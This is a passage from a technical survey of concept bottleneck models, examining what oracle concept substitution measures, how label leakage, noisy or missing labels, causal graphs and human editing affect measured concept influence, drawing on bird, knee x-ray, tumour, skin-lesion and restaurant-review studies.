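With the updater, a sequentially trained model reached 93.9% accuracy on the birds after about 16 corrected groups, compared with about 24 without it. On animal photographs, reaching 98% took 12 corrections instead of 19. The concept predictions improved even more quickly, with the concept loss on the birds falling to a tenth of its original value after 11 corrections instead of 23.

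With the updater, as with the correlation-based update, the measured benefit of correcting one group includes improvements to other groups. The updater can also change predictions before it receives any labels, because its training includes the step before the first correction. If the experimenter runs it only after a correction, the effect of that change is counted as part of the first group's benefit. The experimenter should therefore measure the starting error with the updater on and no labels.

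The updater also adapts to the order of corrections used in its training. When Singhi and colleagues corrected concepts in random order, an updater trained on random order did noticeably better than one trained on correcting the most uncertain concept first. The influence of wing colour can therefore depend on which groups were corrected during the updater's training, even if the encoder, $f$ and the label are unchanged. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* points out that a trained updater has no explicit record of the correlations between concepts, which makes it harder to find out which other concepts a correction will change.

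After an expert corrects some concepts, updating the others using poor estimates of how concepts are related can do more harm than leaving them unchanged. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024), in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, replace each unchecked concept with the average of the most similar concepts that an expert has corrected. This improved bird classification accuracy when they measured similarity by how often concepts occur together in the training labels, mainly when between 20% and 80% of the concepts were known. When they measured similarity using two kinds of learned concept vector, accuracy fell by up to 10%. Whether a correct label seems helpful or harmful can therefore depend on the rule used to update the other concepts.

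### Passing on a correction along a causal graph

*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) arranges the concepts in a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. The model predicts each concept from its direct causes, using a weighted sum whose weights depend on the input. Correcting a concept changes only the concepts downstream of it. If an arrow runs from smoking to bronchitis, correcting "smoker" changes the bronchitis prediction, but correcting "bronchitis" doesn't change "smoker". *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also uses a graph, and gives each concept its own separate input so that a correction doesn't change unrelated concepts.

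In such a model, a group's influence includes improvements to the concepts it affects but not to the concepts that cause it. Groups near the top of the graph tend to have large total effects because many other concepts depend on them. *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) chooses which concepts to correct by their depth in the graph, but notes that this may not be the most efficient order.

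De Felice and colleagues tested whether correcting a concept blocks the influence of its causes. In an invented hiring task based on celebrity photographs, "attractive" affects "qualified", which affects "should be hired". They held "qualified" fixed and switched "attractive" on and off. In their model, the hiring prediction didn't change. In two ordinary bottleneck models and the stochastic one, it changed by 11.8% to 21.9%, because every concept feeds directly into the label predictor $f$. A direct effect in those models reflects what $f$ has learned to use, even if the real cause acts only through another concept.

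Their model also improved fastest after corrections, but the comparison favours it in two ways. The accuracy score averages over the downstream concepts as well as the final answer, so fixing a downstream concept raises the score even if the answer stays the same. The corrections also start at the top of the graph, where a model that passes them downstream benefits most.

The graph may be wrong. De Felice and colleagues learn it from data and then use a language model to settle uncertain arrows. The resulting graph had 10 mistakes on a simulated medical monitoring task with 46 true connections, and 22 on a weather task with 66. A missing arrow makes a cause's estimated total effect too small, and a false arrow adds effects that the cause doesn't have.

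An oracle label for bronchitis records a condition the patient already has rather than causing it, so the label is evidence that the patient may smoke. A model that updates only the concepts downstream of bronchitis doesn't use this evidence. Correlations in both directions are useful for completing a description of one patient, as long as they still hold. Some may be accidental, which is the argument for following causes as the safer choice. The causal graph is the better guide for predicting what would happen if the patient's condition changed.

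### Fixed clinical rules in TRACE

TRACE, the tumour model of Tarek and colleagues, avoids most of this uncertainty because clinical rules specify how its concepts depend on one another. Its dataset contains 361 pairs of scans from patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. Experts classified each pair as complete response, partial response, stable disease or progressive disease, and 63.7% of the pairs were progressive disease.

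Besides the volumes, the encoder estimates the product of the tumour's two largest perpendicular diameters on both scans. Fixed formulas turn these measurements into percentage changes and threshold flags. Growth of at least 25% in the diameter product or 40% in volume indicates progression, while a fall of at least 50% in the product or 65% in volume indicates a partial response. The time between scans and a flag for new lesions enter the model directly. A learned label predictor combines all this into a category.

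When a doctor corrects a volume, TRACE recomputes the percentage change and flags that depend on it. In one case, TRACE predicted a complete response for a patient whose disease was progressing. Correcting two volumes updated those concepts and led to the right category. However, correcting a percentage change does not update the volumes, so the two can still contradict each other.

Both the graph and the fixed formulas seem to matter for accuracy. On the test split where the full model had its best macro F1 score, 0.696, removing the graph reduced the score to 0.355. Keeping the graph but learning the derived concepts instead of computing them reduced it to 0.321. The differences are large, but some categories have very few cases.

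Across all five splits, TRACE scored 0.477 without corrections. Tarek and colleagues then supplied true values for between one and eight concepts and averaged the results. The average was 0.576 when they corrected concepts in order of how much each improved the score on its own, and 0.392 when they corrected them in random order. Random corrections harm performance after more than two concepts.

The gap of 0.184 between the two orders is probably an overestimate. The paper describes ranking the concepts by their gain "in that fold" and reports scores for the same folds, so the ranking was made and judged on the same cases. The dataset has only 26 complete responses, or about five per split, so a concept could rank highly because correcting it happened to fix the predictions for one or two patients.

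A second experiment in the paper's appendix also conflicts with the main result. The score stayed at 0.481 from zero to six ordered corrections, while random corrections reduced it to 0.437 after two and 0.392 after six. Perhaps no single correction helped in that run, so the ranking put concepts with no effect first. For example, the new-lesion flag and the time between scans already have their true values, so replacing them changes nothing. Random corrections lowered the score in both experiments, but only one experiment supports the claim that a few important concepts account for most of the gain.

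Even when every concept is correct, the concepts don't determine the experts' categories. When Tarek and colleagues applied the clinical rules to the true concepts instead of using the learned label predictor, macro F1 was only 0.346. The rules missed all 26 complete responses and 41% of the progressive cases. Tarek and colleagues suggest that the experts also considered steroid use, the patient's clinical condition and disease that the scans can't measure. The concepts are therefore incomplete, and some errors will remain regardless of how correcting one concept affects the others.

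The same rules scored a macro F1 of 0.238 on the predicted concepts, so replacing all the concepts with correct labels improved macro F1 by 0.108. However, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 60.1%. Accuracy depends little on recognising the rarer categories here, because always answering "progressive" would be right 63.7% of the time.

### Combinations the encoder has never seen

Some combinations of concepts are possible but absent from the training data, and a model may handle these badly too. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) is a test built from 38,400 artificial photographs of birds with one attribute changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. It covers 33 species and 768 pairings of a species with a new attribute.

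To make each picture, the generator produced two images side by side, one of the blue jay and one of a bird that naturally has the yellow crown. It shared information between the two early on, then generated them separately. A vision-language model and human reviewers removed pictures in which the change had failed.

The table shows how often models and people recognised the new attribute, how often they correctly left out the old one, and how accurately they judged the same kinds of attribute in ordinary bird photographs.

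| | New attribute recognised | Old attribute left out | Ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck model | 40.8% | 51.6% | 95.9% |
| Joint bottleneck model | 34.3% | 54.0% | 96.1% |
| Concept embedding model | 45.7% | 87.2% | 77.9% |
| People | 94.0% | 96.8% | 79.4% |

The independent model was almost always right about familiar birds, but it still predicted the original attribute for nearly half of the altered ones. In one example, it predicted exactly the same concepts for a blue jay with a yellow crown as for a normal one. Bader and colleagues conclude that the models infer concepts from the species instead of using the relevant part of the bird.

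Part of the failure may have other causes. Some models tend to predict "absent" for everything, which lowers the first column and raises the second. One model trained separately for each concept never predicted the old attribute but detected the new one in only 0.39% of pictures. But a tendency to predict "absent" can't explain why the standard models kept predicting attributes that were no longer there. The artificial images may also contribute, though people had no trouble with them.

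If an encoder works this way, its concept errors occur together, as in the earlier example of a crow with a sparrow's concepts. Correcting one group may then have little direct effect, even though the errors together are serious. An update based on correlations can make any one group look influential, because a single label helps to identify the species and therefore all the other attributes. In both cases the encoder misidentified the species, so the influence of wing colour is a poor measure of how well it recognises wings.

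The benchmark tests the encoder, while oracle substitution gives unfamiliar combinations of concepts to the label predictor $f$. Poor results on the altered pictures therefore don't show that $f$ will misclassify a blue jay whose crown concept has been changed to yellow. But a label predictor trained on true concept labels has also never been trained on such a blue jay, since the standard bird dataset gives every blue jay the same concept profile. An experimenter can test how $f$ responds without any pictures by entering the blue jay's true concepts, changing only the crown group to yellow, and checking whether the prediction is still "blue jay". If many single-group changes like this switch the predicted species, some of the error after partial substitution comes from $f$'s response to unfamiliar combinations, and the measured influence of one group partly reflects that response.

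## Whether the substituted labels are right and independent of the answer

Oracle substitution treats the recorded label as the truth. Attributing a fall in task error to the correction of concept errors therefore requires a fourth premise, that the substituted value is true of this particular input and doesn't leak the answer. To check for leakage, we can ask whether someone who saw only the input could have supplied the label. A radiologist can tell from an x-ray whether there is a bone spur. But the standard bird dataset labels the chest pattern even when a photograph shows only the bird's back, and nobody could tell from that photograph whether the chest is striped.

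### Labels computed from the answer

The substituted labels come from a majority vote that Koh and colleagues took within each species. The vote gives each species its own profile of labels, so the full set of "true" concepts identifies the species. Replacing every prediction with its label therefore effectively gives the label predictor $f$ the right answer in coded form. A low error after full substitution shows only that $f$ can match each profile to its species.

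Labels for a single concept can mislead too. Male red-winged blackbirds are black and females are streaky brown. Suppose a model sorts birds into blackbirds and sparrows by wing colour alone. Most of the blackbirds in the data are male, so the vote labels every blackbird black. The last three columns give the number of wrong answers.

| Birds | Colour in the photograph | Dataset label | Predicted colour | No substitution | Dataset labels | Labels for each photograph |
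|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 female blackbirds | Brown | Black | Brown | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 6 male blackbirds in glare | Black | Black | Brown | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 34 other male blackbirds | Black | Black | Black | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 sparrows | Brown | Brown | Brown | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **100** | | | | **16** | **0** | **10** |

Wing colour has an influence of 16 when the dataset's labels replace the predictions, and 6 when the replacement labels describe each photograph. The encoder correctly predicted the wing colour of the ten females, which the dataset mislabels, but the wrong label leads $f$ to predict the right species.

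Information theory gives the general rule. The information that a concept $C$ carries about the answer $Y$ is

$$I(C;Y) = H(C) - H(C \mid Y)$$

The last term is the variation within a species, and the majority vote sets it to zero. Suppose two species are equally common, and 80% of one and 20% of the other have striped chests. Knowing whether a bird's chest is striped provides about 0.28 of the one bit needed to identify its species, and guessing the species from this is right 80% of the time. After the vote, every bird of the first species is labeled "striped" and no bird of the second is, so the label provides the whole bit.

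Koh and colleagues address part of this problem in their main text by restricting replacement to visible concepts, so that the oracle can't supply the chest pattern of a bird seen from behind. The restriction doesn't help with the female blackbirds, whose brown wings are visible. They call their bird results optimistic for this reason and because the oracle never misidentifies a concept.

An experiment by Skirzyński and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much the vote matters. They trained an ordinary concept bottleneck model on 25 of the bird species, using the crowdworkers' original labels for each photograph. Its accuracy rose from 39.6% to 70.6% when they corrected every concept in the photographs whose predictions seemed likely to change. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* used species-level labels, and its best model reached 98.5% on all 200 species after 32 corrected attributes.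 The experiments also differ in other ways, since the smaller one had about 1,400 images and a single training run, and its labels include the crowdworkers' mistakes. Still, its accuracy after correction was 28 points lower with an eighth as many species, which suggests that the near-perfect scores on the standard dataset depend heavily on the vote.

The knee x-rays don't have this problem, since two knees with the same grade can have different findings, but they have a milder one. Radiologists use these findings to decide the grade, so a single misreading can affect both. Suppose a reader mistakes an artifact for a bone spur and raises the grade because of it. The encoder correctly outputs "no spur", and the model's grade comes out lower than the recorded one. Substituting the reader's label then makes the model's grade match the mistaken one, so the spur's measured influence partly reflects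 the reader's mistake. An independent second reading of the findings would expose such cases.

An easier control is to give each knee the spur label of a randomly chosen knee with the same grade. If the error falls almost as much as it does with the knee's own label, the gain may come entirely from information about the grade. This control is only useful when one group of concepts is replaced at a time, because a complete set of labels from another knee with the same grade should lead to that grade anyway. The swap would have no effect on the standard bird data.

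### Two edits that start from the answer

Two recent papers report large gains from edits that use the answer more openly. In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) replace the list of concepts with captions. A vision-language model writes several captions for each image, and a classifier predicts the class from the captions alone. They then delete phrases from the training captions and record how far the score of the right class drops. The phrases with the largest total drop become that class's top concepts.

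In their intervention test, they took images from the 20 classes the model most often got wrong, added the true class's top concept to every caption and reran the classifier.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers-102 | 60.6% | 72.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 62.3% | 75.2% |
| CUB (birds) | 41.7% | 55.5% |

Nobody checked whether the added phrase was true of the image or already in the caption, so the gains of 12 to 14 points may not show the benefit of telling the model something it had missed. The experimenters looked up the right answer and chose the phrase from a list of phrases included because they push the classifier towards that answer. They had removed class names from the captions to prevent shortcuts, but choosing the phrase this way puts the same information back.

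The test shows that the classifier responds to a single phrase in the expected direction, so its text bottleneck does affect its predictions. But the effect is limited. Even when the hint was chosen using the right answer, the net gain was only about a quarter to a third of the original errors. To measure influence, the experimenters would need a person who doesn't know the class to say which phrases the image supports.

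In *DDxBasis*, Huang, McKay and Durr (2026) make a similar edit to a classifier of medical images. Their model learns 144 concepts without concept labels and pools them into four to six "axes", each of which contrasts two groups of diagnoses. The score of diagnosis $k$ is a sum over the axes, $\ell_k = \sum_j s_{jk} + b_k$, where $s_{jk}$ is the evidence from axis $j$ and $b_k$ is a constant. For each image, the oracle finds the axis whose evidence counts most against the true diagnosis and replaces that evidence with the average from training images of that diagnosis.

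Suppose three axes contribute 1.0, 0.5 and −2.0 to the score of melanoma relative to a harmless mole. The total is −0.5, so the model predicts a mole. If the lesion is a melanoma, the oracle replaces the −2.0 with the melanoma average, say 0.8, which raises the total to 2.3 and corrects the diagnosis. If the same image had been labeled a mole, the oracle would have replaced the 1.0 instead. The image is the same in both cases, so the correction depends on the answer and can't be a fact about how the lesion looks. The original −2.0 may have been accurate, because some melanomas look like moles.

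On skin lesions, this edit raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each diagnosis) from 82.3% to 94.8%. Huang and colleagues call that figure an oracle upper bound. The term is a fair warning, but the figure isn't strictly a bound, because evidence more extreme than the average could fix more cases. They also report that correcting one axis does as much as correcting 12 to 24 single concepts. That comparison is fairer because both corrections use the answer, but the result isn't surprising, since with 144 concepts and four to six axes, each axis pools 24 to 36 concepts on average.

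Another experiment in the same paper avoids the problem. Huang and colleagues drew a green dot on 90% of the melanomas in the training set and on 5% of the other lesions, so the model learned to treat the dot as a sign of melanoma. When they moved the dot to the other lesions at test time, accuracy dropped. They used validation images to identify the axis that represented the dot, then set that axis to its overall training average for every test image. Accuracy rose from 58.1% to 78.0%, while removing the best of the other axes lowered it by 1.2 points. Because the replacement value is the same for every image, whatever its diagnosis, the fall in error is good evidence that the axis was causing the mistakes.

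### Wrong, missing and disputed labels

A label can be independent of the answer and still be wrong. Suppose a single yes-or-no concept determines the answer and $f$ applies the right rule. If the encoder is wrong in a share $p$ of cases and the labels are wrong in a share $q$, substitution changes the task error from $p$ to $q$, and the measured influence is

$$p - q$$

With perfect labels, the influence would equal the encoder's error rate, $p$. If the encoder is wrong 10% of the time and the labels are wrong 20% of the time, the influence is −10 points. Correcting the concept then appears harmful, even though the encoder's errors on it cause every wrong answer.

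Intervention does not reveal mistakes that the encoder shares with the labels. If annotators called dark brown wings black in the training data, the encoder learns to do so too, and replacing its prediction with the label changes nothing.

Errors in the recorded answers also make influences look smaller. If a share $r$ of yes-or-no answers is wrong at random, a true task error of $R$ appears as $r + (1-2r)R$, so every influence is multiplied by $1 - 2r$. With 10% of answers wrong, an influence of 10 points appears as 8.

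When a label is missing, the experimenter has to choose what value to substitute. Skirzyński and colleagues built their benchmark so that labels can go missing at random or more often when the concept is present. In the second setting, a nominal rate of 20% removes 30% of the "present" labels and 10% of the "absent" ones. Suppose the concept determines the answer, 100 of 200 cases have it, and the encoder misses it in 20 of those 100 and makes no other mistakes. With complete labels, substitution would fix all 20 errors, an influence of 10 percentage points. If the experimenter keeps the encoder's prediction wherever a label is missing, substitution fixes 14 errors and the influence is 7 points. If the experimenter instead treats a missing label as "absent", 30 cases that have the concept get the wrong value, so the errors rise from 20 to 30 and the influence is −5 points. This choice comes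 up constantly with chest x-ray data, because a report that doesn't mention a finding hasn't ruled it out.

Other concepts have no single true value. Two careful readers can disagree about whether an email has an "operational tone" or a review praises the service. The experimenter can then compute each concept's influence separately with each reader's labels. If a concept ranks first with one reader's labels and fifth with another's, the ranking depends on the reader as well as the model.

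People may also be unsure of their own answers. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Barker and colleagues, 2023) questions the usual assumption that the person correcting a concept is always certain and right. If a model passes probabilities to $f$, someone who is 70% sure that a concept is present can enter 0.7 instead of 1. A concept embedding model can mix its two vectors in the same proportion. Rounding the answer up to "present" gives $f$ a value that overstates the person's confidence.

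Among the ten most used datasets for concept bottleneck models, Skirzyński and colleagues count six with noisy labels, five with missing labels and eight with subjective concepts. Each dataset has at least one of these problems, though they couldn't check the knee x-ray dataset for noise.

### A task whose true labels are known

This is the main reason they use synthetic robots, whose concept labels are correct for each picture by construction. In the version where one type is rare, a robot belongs to the common type unless it has an open mouth, flat feet and knees. The labels still determine the answer, but only because the type is defined by the robot's parts. Two robots of the same type can have different parts and therefore different labels, unlike two crows in the bird dataset.

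Skirzyński and colleagues corrected the same models with labels from three sources: the true list of parts, a simulated expert that is right 80% of the time on every concept, and a language model. The language model was given a sharper picture of the robot than the concept bottleneck model received, and is right about 80% of the time overall. The table gives the accuracy of an ordinary concept bottleneck model.

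| Source of labels | Rare-type task, at most one correction | Rare-type task, all concepts | Even task, at most one correction | Even task, all concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 83.9% | 83.9% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| True labels | 95.2% | 97.3% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Simulated expert | 89.8% | 90.6% | 88.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model | 84.7% | 87.5% | 83.9% | 83.6% |

On the rare-type task, replacing one predicted concept per robot with its true label raises accuracy by 11.3 points. Using the expert's label raises it by 5.9 points, and using the language model's raises it by 0.8, which is within the variation between training runs. After one replacement, only the true labels and the expert's labels give higher accuracy than always guessing the common type (87.5%).

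The expert and the language model are about equally accurate, so average accuracy can't explain why their labels differ so much in value. The difference comes from the knees. The model's detector does no better than chance on them, and they need correction more often than any other concept. The language model is also at chance on the knees, while the expert is right 80% of the time. To test this explanation, Skirzyński and colleagues exchanged the two sources' answers about knees and left everything else alone. These are the results on the even task with at most one correction:

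| Who answers about knees | Who answers about everything else | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Expert | 88.6% |
| Language model | Expert | 84.0% |
| Expert | Language model | 88.5% |
| Language model | Language model | 83.9% |

The knee answers account for almost the whole difference. Exchanging the answers about any other single concept changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

The expression $p - q$ explains this pattern, and also why the expert's labels help less on the even task as the expert supplies more of them. For knees, $p$ is about 0.5 and the expert's $q$ is 0.2, so a correction removes more concept errors than it adds. For a part that the detector gets wrong only 5% of the time, the same expert's labels add more errors than they remove. The first correction tends to go to the knees and later ones to parts that the model already predicts well, which probably explains the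 fall from 88.6% to 86.0%. Experimenters who use human labels should therefore estimate the labels' accuracy for each concept and compare it with the encoder's.

How much even perfect labels help depends on the concept list. In another version of the even task, the list names six subtypes of foot that occur in the training data, instead of recording whether the feet are pointy or flat. In the test data, 40% of the robots have a subtype that isn't on the list. For these robots, the correct label for all six concepts is "absent", which leaves $f$ with no information about the shape of the feet. After all corrections, the model was right about 77% of these robots and 92% of the others. With the original foot concept, the figures were 91% and 93%.

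Training labels and the labels used for correction can also disagree because they come from different sources. To save money, developers often let a vision-language model label the training images. Skirzyński and colleagues trained a model on robot concepts labelled by CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Writing in the true values lowered its accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. Much of this harm comes from the edit itself. On the robots they edited, accuracy fell by 11.3 points when they wrote in the model's own rounded predictions and by 14.7 when they wrote in the truth. The remaining 3.4 points may reflect a difference in definitions, because $f$ learned "antennae" from CLIP's labels and the true label defines it differently.

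The same contrast appears with real skin images. On a dataset of lesions that clinicians labelled for seven concepts, corrections raised the accuracy of a model trained on the clinicians' labels from 69.0% to 83.8%. A model trained on CLIP's labels started at 69.7%, fell to 60.0% after at most two corrections and ended at 68.8%. An experimenter who tested only the second model might conclude that its concept errors don't matter.

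### Whether people realise the oracle's gain

An oracle corrects every wrong concept and leaves every right one alone. Bogani and colleagues tested what people do instead, with 705 participants across two experiments. One group judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and the other judged which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. They discuss only one earlier study that let people edit a concept bottleneck model, in which Furby and colleagues (2025) had only 13 lay participants per condition play blackjack. Furby and colleagues found some benefit from editing, particularly when the model was less accurate, but participants had to set yes-or-no concepts with a sliding scale.

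Bogani and colleagues used simple models with six concepts each. The email concepts, such as "time pressure" and "operational tone", leave room for interpretation, while bird concepts such as "striped chest" are easier to see. To deal with the problem of species-level labels, they chose only photographs in which all six features were clearly visible and checked the labels by hand.

Each participant received one of four kinds of support, chosen at random, and classified ten items. The model was right on eight of them, so anyone who always followed it would score 80%. The table shows how often participants' final answers were right.

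| Support | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Model's answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Model's answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Comparing the last two rows shows the value of editing, because both groups saw the same information but only the second could change it. Being able to edit added nothing for emails and one percentage point for birds, which is well within chance. Seeing the concepts may have helped. On birds, participants who saw them did significantly better than those without support, while those who saw only the model's answer did not. On emails the model got wrong, participants who saw the concepts but couldn't edit them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the model's answer.

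The average conceals large differences in behaviour. About a third of the people who could edit the concepts never did so (31 of 87 for emails and 30 of 86 for birds). The edits were aimed at the right places, but not very accurately:

| | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong concepts that people changed | 22% | 33% |
| Share of right concepts that people changed | 9% | 5% |
| Accuracy on items with at least one edit | 82% | 88% |
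| Accuracy on items without edits | 83% | 79% |

Whether such edits improve the concepts depends on how many were already wrong. If 100 of 1,000 values were wrong, people editing at the bird rates would correct 33 of them and make 45 of the 900 right ones wrong. At the email rates, they would correct 22 and make 81 wrong. The corrections outnumber the new mistakes only if more than about 13% of the bird values or 29% of the email values are wrong. This calculation is somewhat harsh, since some of the changes may have been experiments to see how the model would respond.

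For birds, results were nine points better on items with edits than on items without, and the statistical analysis allowed for differences between participants and between items. But people chose when to edit, and they may have done so when they already knew the answer. Leaving out the participants who never edited raises the accuracy of the editable-concepts group to 86%, which is significantly better than the 79% with the model's answer alone. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that more motivated people may have chosen to edit, but doubt that this explains everything, because the same exclusion made no difference for emails. However, the email concepts were harder to judge, so motivated people may have had less to gain from them.

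Editing may also have lowered participants' trust in the model. In both experiments, participants who edited concepts rated the model lower than the label-only group did on whether it could outperform a human novice. The other trust ratings showed no clear difference, so this is weak evidence. If the effect is real, it could limit the gain from corrections, because a person who has just found several mistakes in the concepts may ignore the model's new answer even when it is right. Oracle experiments can't detect this because they score the model's answer, not the person's decision.

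A developer can use the same procedure to measure how much corrections would help in practice. The intended users label the concepts for a few hundred test cases without seeing the model's predictions or the right answers, and the developer substitutes their labels for the recorded ones. If correcting bone spurs lowers the error by 12 points with the recorded labels but by 3 with the users' labels, better training on spurs may still be worthwhile, but asking these users to check for spurs will recover only a quarter of the gain.

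## What causal conclusion the measurement supports, and whether it guides repair

Suppose replacing bone-spur predictions with labels lowers a knee model's error by 12 points. The experiment measures how that replacement affects the model's error. It doesn't test whether a better spur detector would remove those errors, or whether removing a patient's spurs would cure the arthritis.

| Question | What changes | What stays the same |
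|---|---|---|
| What would this model answer if it received the true concept values? | The values that enter the label predictor $f$ | The trained model and the patient |
| What would the system achieve with a better encoder? | The encoder, and $f$ after retraining | The patient |
| What would happen to the patient if the concept itself changed? | The patient's knee | Whatever the concept doesn't affect |

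Oracle substitution answers the question about the trained model directly, as long as the labels are right, because the experimenter makes exactly the change that the question describes. Predicting what a better encoder would achieve takes four more assumptions:

- The input contains the missing information. If an x-ray is too blurry to show a spur, no encoder can detect it reliably.
- The better encoder's outputs affect $f$ in the same way as labels do, even where the encoder remains uncertain.
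- Training the encoder on one concept group leaves its other predictions alone. A single network predicts all ten knee findings, so more training on spurs can also change the narrowing predictions.
- Retraining $f$ doesn't change the size of the gain.

The assumption about retraining can fail in either direction. If $f$ has learned to give little weight to an unreliable encoder, as in the earlier example with 75% accuracy, retraining $f$ on better predictions can lower the error further than replacing the predictions with labels does. Suppose instead that an encoder reports every spur rating one level too low, and $f$ learned from true ratings. Labels remove all the resulting errors, but so does retraining $f$ to add one level, so the spurs have a large influence even though the encoder doesn't need repair.

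### Correcting a concept and treating a patient

Correcting a concept in the model is different from treating a patient. Koh and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which swelling is highly correlated with the arthritis grade but doesn't cause it. A model can still use swelling to predict the grade, and correcting its swelling predictions can still improve its accuracy.

Suppose 40 of 100 patients have arthritis, and only those 40 have swelling. The model diagnoses arthritis whenever it detects swelling, but it misses the swelling in eight patients and so misses their arthritis. Replacing its swelling predictions with correct labels fixes all eight diagnoses. If a doctor then gives all 40 patients a drug that removes only the swelling, they still have arthritis, but the model misses every case even with correct swelling labels. The 8-point influence was real, but it depended on a correlation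 between swelling and arthritis that the drug removed.

Estimating the effect of treatment requires a causal model of the disease. Swelling would have to cause arthritis, the analysis would have to account for anything that affects both, and the drug would have to work only through the swelling. De Felice and colleagues give a similar warning about a lung cancer model with the concepts "smoker" and "cough". Someone who reads both as causes could conclude that coughing less reduces the risk of cancer. Observational data alone generally can't show which concepts are causes, because several causal graphs can fit the same correlations. For this reason, *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, which trains a model to make its concepts' effects on the output add up, limits its claims to the model's own concepts and outputs.

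### When something else affects the labels

A hidden cause can also distort the concept labels. Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, show a photograph of a pelagic cormorant whose back and upper tail an annotator marked as definitely green. The species averages for these two labels are only 0.12 and 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. They attribute the mistake to reflections and the colour of the image. Because the surroundings affect both the photograph and the annotation, an encoder can learn to predict "green back" from a green background. An encoder may therefore match these labels more closely just because it is better at using the background.

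Bahadori and Heckerman remove this distortion with a method that economists use, called instrumental variables. They assume that an annotation $c$ is the sum of a part $a(y)$ that depends on the species, a part $h(u)$ that depends on the hidden cause $u$, and noise. If $u$ and the noise are independent of the species, averaging the annotations within each species gives

$$\mathbb{E}[c \mid y] = a(y) + \text{constant}$$

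They train the encoder to predict these averages from the image, then train the label predictor on the encoder's outputs. On the bird data, the model's top five guesses included the right species for 49.3% of photographs, up from 39.5%. On artificial data, the ordinary method's bias didn't disappear as the dataset grew, so collecting more labels of the same kind wouldn't have removed it.

The independence assumption is doubtful for birds. Cormorants live near water, so their photographs probably contain more green reflections than those of woodland birds. Averaging within the species preserves that difference. The averages may be good training targets, but like the majority-vote labels, they would reveal the species if used in oracle substitution.

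### Comparing estimates with edited text

Researchers can check an estimated concept effect against pairs of inputs that differ only in that concept. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) created such pairs from 2,299 restaurant reviews. Crowdworkers rewrote each review to change only what it said about the food, service, ambiance or noise. For example, they might turn praise for the lobster into a complaint or remove any mention of it. Five other workers checked how each version described the four aspects, and five rated it from one to five stars. The dataset has 15,089 texts, and 99% of the edits achieved their goal according to most of the workers who checked them.

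The effect of an edit on a model that predicts the star rating is the model's output on the edited text minus its output on the original. This is CaCE for a single example. Abraham and colleagues also measured how much the same kinds of edit changed people's ratings, so the model can be compared with human readers. The table gives the average change in stars when an aspect goes from negative to positive, using a version of the language model BERT trained on the reviews.

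| Aspect | People's ratings | Model's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the two sets of effects well aligned, and both sets rank the aspects in the same order. But the model responds to service about 45% more strongly than people do, so its response would be a poor estimate of how much improving service raises a rating.

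The dataset was meant mainly to test methods that estimate a concept's effect without seeing the edited text. A simple baseline did best. It finds another real review with the same four aspect values as the edited one and uses the model's output on that review instead. Only two of the six other methods matched it on any of the three error measures.

In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) argue that human edits are an imperfect standard, since an editor changes a text's wording but not the process that produced it. They generate artificial job applications, nurse interviews and medical posts from explicit causal graphs. In the job applications, changing an applicant's gender can also change education and work experience, and a language model then rewrites the text using the new values. Edits written by a language model had beaten matching on CEBaB, but on the new data their average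 error was 0.55, compared with 0.34 for the best matching method. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating human editors, which helps only if human edits are the standard.

Part of the disagreement may therefore come from the difference between direct and total effects. Like CaCE, neither benchmark measures influence.

### Choosing which predictor to retrain

Nushi and colleagues had people correct a component's output to simulate a repair before anyone built it. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into a Graph of Concept Predictors* uses simulated corrections to decide what to retrain. In it, Yu and Zhao (2026) train a small text classifier to imitate a large language model, LLaMA-3-70B. The large model lists yes-or-no concepts that matter for the task, identifies which depend on which, and labels the training texts. The small model has a separate predictor for each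 concept. Each predictor's inputs are the text and the outputs for the concept's parents, which are the concepts it depends on. In a restaurant review, for example, the overall impression depends on the food and the service, and the final rating depends on the overall impression.

Let $h_0$ be the encoded text, $h_j^\star$ the recorded label for node $j$, and $\mathrm{pa}(j)$ its parents. After correcting the nodes in $S$, the model uses

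$$\tilde{h}_j^S = \begin{cases} h_j^\star & \text{if } j \in S \\ f_j\big(h_0,\, \tilde{h}^S_{\mathrm{pa}(j)}\big) & \text{if } j \notin S \end{cases}$$

Each correction therefore also changes the nodes that depend on it. The score of node $i$ is the fall in the final loss when it receives its label after its parents have already received theirs:

$$\Delta_i = R(\mathrm{pa}(i)) - R(\mathrm{pa}(i) \cup \{i\})$$

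Correcting the parents first separates a predictor's own mistakes from those it inherits. Suppose the service predictor misses a complaint in 12 reviews, and in each of them the overall impression and the final rating are then wrong too. The impression predictor makes five more mistakes of its own. Correcting the impression alone fixes 17 ratings, while correcting the service fixes 12, so influence alone would direct the developer to the impression predictor. With parents corrected first, the impression's score is 5 and the service's is still 12. (Yu and Zhao use the log loss, so a correction also counts if it only makes a right answer more confident.)

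In each round, the method adds newly labelled texts, computes the scores, retrains the few predictors with the highest scores and freezes the rest. For each selected concept, the large model writes about 200 extra training examples.

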